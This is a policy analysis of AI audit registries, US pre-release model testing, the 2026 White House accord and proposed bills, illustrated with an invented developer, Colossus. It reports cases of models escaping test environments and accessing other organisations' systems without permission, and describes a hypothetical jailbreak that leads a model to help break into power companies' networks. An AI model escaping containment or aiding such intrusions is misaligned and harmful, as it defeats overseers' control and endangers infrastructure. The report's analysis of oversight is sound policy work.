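It is hard to tell how much the audits improved the platforms. The share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, and some of that drop probably reflects real improvement. Platforms added contact points and support for more languages during the year, and negative opinions about recommendation systems disappeared. But the 2025 figures include four new services and X's new auditor, and they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Some results got worse. In 2025, 43% of the reports had a negative opinion on the basic duty to tell people promptly what the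 platform decided about content they reported and how they can appeal.

The platforms at least face enforcement by a regulator, the European Commission. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. Three had finished, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine.

### The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will create a public registry of AI products. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as a hiring program, the provider will have to enter its name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. The provider will also have to add the instructions for use and any certificate from an outside assessor. But many providers can do the EU's conformity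 assessment themselves, and no entry has to include an audit report.

Public authorities will have to register the high-risk systems they use, but private employers won't. So an applicant could look up a hiring program and still not know whether the company that rejected her used it.

Some entries will not be public. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers. Police have more reason to hide exactly how their software works than to hide that they have it, because a public entry with only the maker's name and the software's general purpose would give criminals very little help.

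In 2026, the EU nearly dropped the most useful part of the database, the entries for systems that providers consider exempt. A provider can decide that its system is exempt even though it belongs to a high-risk category, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The original Act required the provider to register such a system anyway. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending that requirement in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states restored the requirement (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). Parliament adopted the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*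 (2026)), and it became law that summer.

Under the Commission's version, a hiring program's absence from the database would have been as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. The final version requires a provider that claims an exemption to put the claim on record, where a regulator or a competitor can dispute it. But a provider that thinks its product falls outside the high-risk categories altogether still registers nothing.

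The Omnibus also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so no one can yet measure how many providers comply.

### Clinical trials

Public registration has a much longer record in medicine. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies, in 2000, and a 2007 law required many trials of drugs and devices to use it. The people responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the main data, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Congress wanted to stop companies from publishing only their successful trials, and companies could likewise publish only favorable AI audits.

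The law seems to have worked well for one group of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs between 2005 and 2014. Companies had registered all 41 trials that the law covered and reported results for all of them in the registry. Of the 101 trials that the law did not cover, companies had registered 64% and reported results in the registry for 10%.

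The companies also reported their trials more fully and accurately in medical journals. Of the 29 older trials without a positive result, ten were never published and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six of the newer trials without a positive result were published, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials is a small sample, and journals were tightening their own rules in the same years, so the law may not explain all of the improvement.

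These trials were also the most likely to comply. Each supported an application to the FDA, which already had the results and could refuse to approve the drug. Companies posted 78% of the results within 30 days of approval. Fines explain little of this compliance, because the FDA had no working system of fines until it issued a rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

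By contrast, researchers with no legal duty to post results usually did not post them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 30 leading British universities had 1,468 trials in the same registry whose results were overdue by international standards, about 90% of those due. Only four clearly broke the American law, although the true number was probably higher because a court had recently extended the law to older trials.

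The British study could distinguish breaking the law from failing to follow good practice, which Wright and colleagues could not do in New York. The American law covers any "applicable clinical trial". Whether a trial qualifies depends mostly on facts such as the type of product and the phase of the trial, and outsiders can check many of these facts in the registry. If New York had defined a hiring tool as any program that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues recommend, an employer could no longer escape the law by changing how it describes its recruiters' use of the tool.

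Even reported results were often inconsistent. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles in leading medical journals on the same late-stage trials and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Some of the discrepancies were probably small, but the researchers could find them only because the registry gave them a second account of each trial. An AI audit registry could allow a similar check by putting each developer's own safety report next to the auditor's.

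### When publication changed conduct

The drug companies changed because they needed something from the FDA, the agency that wanted their results. Fines can also change companies' behavior if they expect to pay them, but New York never imposed the fines it threatened. The FRONTIER Act would also rely mainly on fines, so the Under Secretary would need to impose them early, preferably the first time a large developer misses an audit deadline. Barring a developer from releasing its next model until it has filed its previous audit would be stronger still, and closer to what the FDA could do.

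Companies also need to expect that hiding a bad audit will hurt them more than publishing it. In New York, they could expect the opposite. It would be better to penalize companies that don't publish than to protect them from lawsuits based on what they publish, because that protection would deprive rejected applicants and injured patients of good evidence. The notice that auditors would file with the registry at the start of each audit would make unpublished audits easy to spot.

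This only helps if people can tell who has to file. The FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds make that fairly clear. The Secure AI Act's capability test is vaguer, so the public couldn't distinguish a developer that left a dangerous model out of the registry from one whose model is harmless. Congress could borrow the EU's solution and require any developer with a model above some modest size to register its reasons for thinking the model is exempt.

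Most of this evidence is about disclosure rather than whether the products got better. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144. But the recruiters who replaced the software might be more biased than it was, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

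## How review before release works in the United States today

The United States has no public registry of AI audits, but federal officials already test some models before release. No law requires developers to allow this testing. The system is formally voluntary and consists of agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an executive order from June 2026, and a framework that the White House has shown to selected companies but not to the public. In the same month as the order, however, the government used a different power to take two Anthropic models off the market, which presumably puts pressure on other developers to cooperate.

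### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Both companies promised access to their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the first two to match new instructions from the Secretary of Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the deals as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

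If Colossus, the invented company with a model that excels at hacking, had such an agreement, it would give CAISI its next model before launch. CAISI often gets versions with weak safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some of the work could take place in classified facilities, where testers can compare the model's answers with secret information about real weapons and intrusions. CAISI would share its findings with Colossus and hope for "voluntary product improvements," but Colossus would decide what to do because CAISI cannot order changes.

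By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. This shows that the agency can get access to such models and test them. It is weak evidence that the testing makes models safer, because CAISI did not disclose how many tests found a serious problem or led a company to fix one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

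Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also on a voluntary basis. The law firm Skadden considers the institute's role in testing models more institutionalized than the American one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

### A month's access under the executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, allows the government up to 30 days of access to each model. In May he had abandoned an earlier draft that would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

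In the White House text, those 30 days come before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and not before public release, as Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. The partners could be banks or power companies that want to find the flaws in their own systems before criminals do. Suppose Colossus wants to give a model to several banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. The process would go roughly like this:

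- *Before August.* Colossus asks officials whether its model is a covered frontier model. They measure its hacking skills with the classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.
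- *From August 2.* The government has access to the model, under rules that protect Colossus's secrets. Colossus and officials choose the trusted partners together.
- *September 1.* The banks get the model and start looking for flaws in their software.
- *October 1.* Colossus releases the model to the public.

The government and the banks would therefore share the 60 days before the public release. But the order sets no minimum time between the banks' access and the public release, so Colossus could give the model to the banks on Monday and to the public on Tuesday.

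Officials share the benchmark results with developers "as appropriate", so Colossus might learn that its model is covered without learning its score. The order sets no pass mark for the month of access, requires no report at the end, and has no provision for what happens if officials find something alarming. The month of access makes more sense as a head start for defenders than as a safety inspection. Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies find software flaws, check that they are real and distribute the fixes. A strong hacking model is very useful for that work, even if it hasn't passed a test.

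A 30-day head start is better than none, but it is short. A large bank can probably fix an urgent flaw in a few days, but a rural hospital with old equipment and one technician may need months, if the manufacturer still issues fixes at all. The 90 days in the abandoned draft would have been much more useful to the hospital. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the review might be too short to identify a model's risks.

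### The NSA as judge and customer

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. This has advantages, because the NSA employs some of the government's best hackers and is used to running secret tests.

However, the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has reason to want some flaws left unfixed. If Colossus's model found a hole in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army use, CISA would want to close it, and the NSA might prefer to use it for a while. Both agencies would be involved in the clearinghouse, but the order has no rule for settling this disagreement.

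The national security agencies are also customers. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency eager to use a model may not be the best judge of whether its developer should slow down. CAISI, which the Commerce Department describes as industry's main point of contact for testing, has a milder version of the same problem, because the department also promotes American business.

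Collecting models and test results in one place creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that foreign spies or criminals might target the federal systems that hold them. A thief who stole the list of flaws found by Colossus's model could exploit those flaws without having the model.

### What the licensing disclaimer covers

By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's lawyers concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release. Colossus would not violate the order by refusing to share its model, or by sharing it and ignoring every warning.

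The disclaimer prevents officials from using that section of the order as the basis for a licence, but it doesn't remove any power they have under other laws, such as export laws. It is also hard to enforce because the order, like most executive orders, ends with a clause that prevents anyone from using it to sue the government. Colossus could complain that officials were running a disguised licensing scheme, but it would need some other law to take them to court.

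Companies that don't take part could also be at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues found no penalty in the order for staying out, but they warned that these companies might have more trouble winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming trusted partners. WilmerHale expected that the order's terms might spread to procurement standards and contracts over time. Midway could probably ignore these risks because its customers are mostly hospitals, but a developer that sells to the Pentagon probably couldn't.

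### Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Four releases in 2026 tested the relationship between the government and the developers. All four came before the framework existed, so they are better evidence of how officials behave than of how the framework works.

| Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos (April) | Anthropic announced the model but held it back from the public | The company |
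| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Export controls effectively took both off the market until Anthropic had improved security | The government |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (July 9) | OpenAI released it after working closely with the government | The company, after government review |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 21) | Google announced that the government had had access before release | The company, after government access |

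*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway newsletter, 2026) traces the executive order to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Anthropic did this voluntarily, which shows that a developer can act cautiously without a review. But officials would not want to rely on that, because if Lockpick had built an equally dangerous model that spring and needed the money, it could have started selling the model immediately.

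On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted much more forcefully by placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This effectively took the models off the market, according to Forlini. A company often can't verify where its online users are from, so a ban on foreign users can easily become a ban on everyone. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

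On the most favourable reading, this was a success, because officials saw a danger, the company dealt with it, and the public got the models back. But Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell its product, which is close to needing a licence, and it had no published standard to work towards. People who call the American system "de facto licensing" can cite this case.

The charge is only partly right. A company that needs a licence must get permission every time, whereas under the American system Colossus can release any model unless officials act to stop it. But a real licence would be better for developers in one respect, because an applicant usually knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal. Anthropic's competitors could learn from the June episode that the government might withdraw a model, but not how to make sure it wouldn't withdraw theirs.

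This probably makes the voluntary review more attractive than its terms suggest. If Colossus shares its model early, it may hear about an objection while it can still fix the problem quietly, rather than after a million customers have started using the model. But the order does not guarantee that a model will be safe from export controls after 30 days of access, so Colossus could still lose its product even if it cooperates fully.

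OpenAI's experience in July was smoother. The government worked closely with the company before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. It is hard to tell whether officials found nothing serious, found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or didn't look very hard. A short public statement on what they tested and whether the company changed anything would have shown which of these happened without helping an attacker.

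### The framework that nobody can read

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to write the voluntary framework. On August 4, officials met companies at the White House to go through it. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models.

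Officials finished the framework that month. Leaks have revealed some of its contents, including the exemption for open-weight models, the vague "state-of-the-art" standard and the security conditions for models under review. The order itself reveals the time limit and who makes the decisions. A developer would still need to know several other things before it could sensibly volunteer:

- what officials will do with the model during the 30 days
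- whether they will tell the developer what they found
- what happens if they object to the release
- how they choose the trusted partners
- whether they must return or delete the model afterwards
- whether a developer can challenge any of these decisions

The White House may have good answers to all of them, but it has shared them only with the companies it selected.

### The argument over secrecy

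The strongest reason for secrecy is that both developers and attackers could exploit a published benchmark. The framework might also describe how agencies protect the models they receive, and publishing those details could help someone steal the models. Companies may speak more openly about their weaknesses if the terms of the conversation are private, although keeping only their disclosures confidential would achieve the same thing. The White House did not make clear which of these reasons it had. Forlini wrote that the secrecy might be for national security or come from not wanting input from outside experts.

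These arguments are much stronger for keeping tests secret than for keeping procedures secret. The administration has already published the 30-day limit and the NSA director's role, which suggests that such information isn't dangerous. An attacker gains nothing from knowing whether a developer can appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy makes the rules less voluntary, because a company can't really volunteer for a program whose terms it hasn't seen.

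On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking for the framework to be published. The signers span an unusually broad political range, from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and limited government, to the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, which usually want more regulation. They conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

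The groups wrote that the framework gives the government the power to deny or restrict the public's access to new models. The order gives no such power, at least on WilmerHale's reading. But the groups were still right to worry, because the June episode shows that officials can deny or restrict access by other means, and under the framework they learn earlier which models to use those means on.

Their argument that secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage is more convincing. The choice of trusted partners also matters commercially. A security firm that gets Colossus's model a month before competing firms can find flaws and sell fixes that the others don't yet know about. Outsiders can't check whether officials choose the partners fairly unless they can see how officials choose them.

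Political donations make that harder to ignore. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation is not evidence that OpenAI got special treatment under the framework, but published criteria would let outsiders check whether donors and their competitors face the same rules.

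The coalition also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. If the House debates mandatory audits and the Senate debates mandatory access for the NSA, members should know what voluntary review has found and where it has failed. Officials could show sensitive parts to a committee in private, as they already do with intelligence programs.

Despite the letter, the framework was still secret in mid-October. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has also taken the dispute to court, which could at least force the government to explain its reasons.

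The best compromise would be to publish the procedure but keep the test questions, the threshold score and details of the government's own security classified. The administration could also list the models it has reviewed, some months after their release if necessary, with the dates of access and whether the developer made changes. The list would contain much less information than an audit report, but it would show whether Colossus and its rivals get equal treatment.

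### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

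The accord takes up about a page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
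2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Suppose Colossus is training an agent that should not be able to reach the internet. Its engineers would block the connection and set an alarm. The internal team would test the alarm, and the outside auditor would check that both the block and the alarm worked. If the alarm failed and took three weeks to repair, the board committee would ask why. Banks have long divided responsibility for risk in a similar way.

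The accord's main advantage over the executive order is that it covers training. A review tied to release could easily miss problems like those the companies have disclosed. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident in which its models reached beyond their test environment.

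The promise on independent assessment is the weakest part, because "auditor or evaluator" covers anything from a full audit to a single test. Colossus could hire someone to spend a week testing one alarm and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, made a related complaint in Fortune on November 6 that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or set a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties before the work begins, and an independent check on the quality of their work.

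Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai would benefit if companies had to buy them. Readers can still check the criticism themselves, because the accord is short and it's easy to see how little it defines. Desai's interest matters more for the proposed solution, because strict accreditation rules would suit an established firm like Schellman and might exclude a small research group that knows frontier models better. Desai does acknowledge that the work requires expertise in both model testing and traditional auditing, and that neither kind of specialist is automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

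The accord also lets the company keep the results private. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything or tell the government. In early October, AI companies were still arguing with evaluators over who would control publication. A hospital choosing between Colossus and Commons would therefore learn very little from the accord, even if both companies followed it.

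It is also unclear what happens to a company that doesn't follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's description seems more accurate. The FTC might pursue a company for deception if it falsely told customers it was following the accord, but a company that quietly skipped its assessment would probably face only embarrassment if anyone found out.

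The accord leaves room for future laws or regulations, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He was under some pressure to do more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

In the meantime, the signers have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could start with AEF-1, the existing standard for evaluators. Adopting it would cost them almost nothing and prevent a company from presenting a week's work by a friendly consultant as an independent audit.

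## Proposals to make review or approval compulsory

Colossus could refuse the government early access to its models and skip the accord's outside assessment without breaking any law. Four proposals would change that, three of them bills in Congress and the fourth a memo from the think tank Third Way. The mildest would make developers hand over a model before release, and the strictest would ban the release of any model that fails a review.

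Suppose Colossus plans to launch its next model on October 1. On September 24, a tester finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. The model then helps the tester break into the networks of several power companies. Colossus thinks criminals are unlikely to find the same jailbreak and wants to launch on time.

| Date | Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Third Way memo |
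|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Last day to give the NSA the model | Nothing due | No set date; Colossus supplies what the Energy Department requests | No set date; the review is under way |
| September 24 | The NSA can advise Colossus to fix the problem | If Colossus's IVO judges the danger imminent, it has until September 27 to alert the Secretary of Commerce | The Energy Department can put the problem in its report | The model may fail |
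| October 1 | Colossus can launch | Colossus can launch unless the Secretary has suspended the model | Colossus can launch if it has "participated" in testing | Colossus can't launch a model that failed |

### Access for the NSA

Under the Secure AI Act, Mark Warner's Senate bill, Colossus would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the model's weights and the software needed to run it, so testers could remove the safeguards themselves. The NSA would also run a secure facility where power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could try the model against their own systems before its public release. This might be the most useful part of the bill in the example, because the power companies could start fixing their networks before the launch.

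Colossus could ignore the NSA's advice. The law firm King & Spalding described this arrangement as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It also noted that the bill has no procedure for disputing test results and does not cover what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. The second gap matters little to Colossus, which could launch on October 1 even if the NSA had not finished.

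Under the enforcement clause, a developer that fails to give access on time owes a fine for each day its model is on sale without the NSA's guidance, but the NSA has no deadline for writing that guidance. If Colossus gave access three weeks late, its fines might keep growing until the NSA finished the guidance.

However, the Attorney General would first have to send Colossus a notice giving it seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA access it. If Colossus launched on October 1 without telling the NSA and received the notice on October 20, it could sell the model until October 27, then withdraw it and owe no fine, although it would presumably have to wait 21 days before launching again. Commons could not avoid the fine this way because its model is open.

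The bill sets no fine at all for failing to enter a model in its public registry.

### Power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill does not require anyone outside Colossus to examine a model before launch. Colossus's IVO would report at least every six months, but the report might not come before October 1.

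If the IVO found the jailbreak and alerted the Secretary, the process could go like this:

1. *Provisional order.* The Secretary makes a preliminary decision, normally after giving Colossus a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an extreme emergency, the Secretary can act first and hear from Colossus later. Suppose Colossus receives the order on September 29.
2. *Hearing.* Colossus has until October 9 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
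3. *Final order.* The provisional order lapses by November 13. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. *Court.* Colossus can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, but the model stays suspended unless the court decides otherwise.

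Until there is a final order, the bill allows only constitutional challenges to the provisional one, so Colossus could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered the evidence. That seems acceptable in a real emergency, especially since the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the hearing is a weak protection because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would run it.

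Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no published standard to meet when the government took its models off the market in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop officials from using any other method. But officials might be able to avoid this rule by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival.

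The definition of "imminent" is too loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster, so a risk can count as imminent even if the disaster is not. One Secretary could suspend almost any model that is good at hacking, while another could wait for signs of an attack. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a few months.

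An order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the Secretary suspended Commons's model, Commons would have to stop distributing it, but people with no connection to Commons could keep using their copies.

### Testing at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and would ban the release of any covered model whose developer did not take part. On request, developers would have to supply their code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. Testers would attack the safeguards at least as hard as criminals are expected to, and developers would get a formal report on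 the risks found.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet and makes nobody responsible for approving models, so a model could be released even with a very unfavorable report. Biometric Update nevertheless described the bill's process as "pre-market approvals".

The bill doesn't define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. If participating means handing over the model and answering questions, Colossus could finish quickly. If it means staying until the tests end, the department could delay a launch indefinitely by working slowly, even though it has no power to reject the model. The ban would also apply as soon as the bill became law, while the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from releasing a covered model until the program existed.

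The sponsors wanted the program to produce evidence for later laws. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is sensible because Congress would learn how well the tests work before deciding whether a failed test should block a release.

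### A test the model must pass

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a Third Way memo, proposes that a frontier model that fails its review should not go on sale. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could run the reviews. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could put pressure on it. IVOs would be less exposed to that pressure, but the developers would pay them.

Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The criticism is fair because the power to suspend a model is useful only if somebody discovers the danger in time.

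Sexton's main evidence for a compulsory review is the government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The administration then imposed the export controls and later lifted them without explaining what had changed. Sexton adds that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though it had similar capabilities. The cited comparison is about coding, so it is weak evidence that the models were equally good at hacking. But the missing explanation is a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the two companies fairly.

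The memo doesn't set a standard for passing, and Colossus's launch would depend on that standard. It also doesn't set a time limit, a penalty or a way to appeal. If any jailbreak meant failure, probably few models would pass. A better standard would be based on how much harm the jailbroken model could do, how hard the jailbreak is to find, and how quickly the developer can block it.

Sexton denies wanting to give the government "a standing veto" and argues that it already has one. But if CAISI ran the reviews, Third Way's plan would also give the government a veto. The better defence of the plan is that officials would have to follow known rules when using that veto.

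### What the leading developers want

In June and July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model.

OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of models in NTIA's 2023 consultation, but its position in June 2026 was milder. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has enough staff and expertise. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

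OpenAI still wants more than the voluntary system, and publishing the findings would put some pressure on Colossus. But OpenAI no longer proposes licences, even though the models it once thought might need them have presumably arrived. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

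Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also praised the House effort, calling many provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's earlier proposal "thoughtful and worthy of support" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Lehane wrote this eight days before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, so it does not amount to support for the final bill's emergency orders.

Anthropic came to support stricter rules. Its chief executive, Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company supported laws that required only disclosure, because it thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. That power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated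 AI research that could make the other three worse. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism, in which Anthropic has a clear interest. The government took Anthropic's models off the market two days after the essay came out.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI testing body based on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that testing could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States once the evaluations had proved effective. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it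 found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

A body that depends on developers for funding might take years to decide that the evaluations are effective, because that decision would restrict developers. Congress would do better to set a date and give the decision to someone else.

All three companies signed the White House accord in September, which commits them to much less than any of these plans.

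### What breaking the rules would cost

Colossus has taken in $60 billion over three years, or about $55 million a day and $3.3 billion every 60 days. The table compares that $3.3 billion with the fines for breaking each rule for 60 days.

| Violation | Fine per day | Fine for 60 days | Share of Colossus's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: not registering as a developer | $10,000 | $600,000 | 0.02% |
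| Secure AI Act: not giving the NSA early access | At least $100,000 | At least $6 million | At least 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act: breaking the reporting, audit or assessment rules | Up to $1 million | Up to $60 million | Up to 1.8% |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill: not taking part in testing | At least $1 million | At least $60 million | At least 1.8% |
| FRONTIER Act: violating an emergency order | Up to $10 million | Up to $600 million | Up to 18% |

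Biometric Update thought that $1 million a day would hurt even the largest AI companies. Colossus takes in that much every 26 minutes.

Total revenue is a slightly unfair comparison, because a developer deciding whether to launch illegally would weigh the fine against the new model's revenue. Suppose the new model brings in a tenth of Colossus's revenue, or $5.5 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would leave the developer most of that money, while $10 million a day would make the launch a clear loss. The two Senate bills set minimum fines, so a court could go higher, but neither bill gives guidance on how much higher.

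The same fines are much harder on small companies. Midway takes in about $365,000 a day, so a $1 million fine is nearly three days' revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its legislative proposal, would tie penalties to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. This is a better approach. A fine of 2% of annual revenue, for example, would cost Colossus $400 million and Midway about $2.7 million.

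The FRONTIER Act also sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an emergency order. Executives would probably worry more about prison than about any of the fines.

### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of compulsory review, including Sexton and Amodei, often compare AI to medicines. Amodei also compares it to cars and airplanes. White House officials have publicly resisted what Axios calls "an FDA for AI". How well the comparison with medicines works depends on what a developer would have to prove and how.

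A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is poor, and the company has to wait until the FDA decides. Most of the AI proposals reverse this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify stopping a model. Under the Secure AI Act and OpenAI's plan, the developer can go ahead if the government doesn't finish in time. Third Way's plan is the closest to drug approval, but its memo doesn't specify who must prove what.

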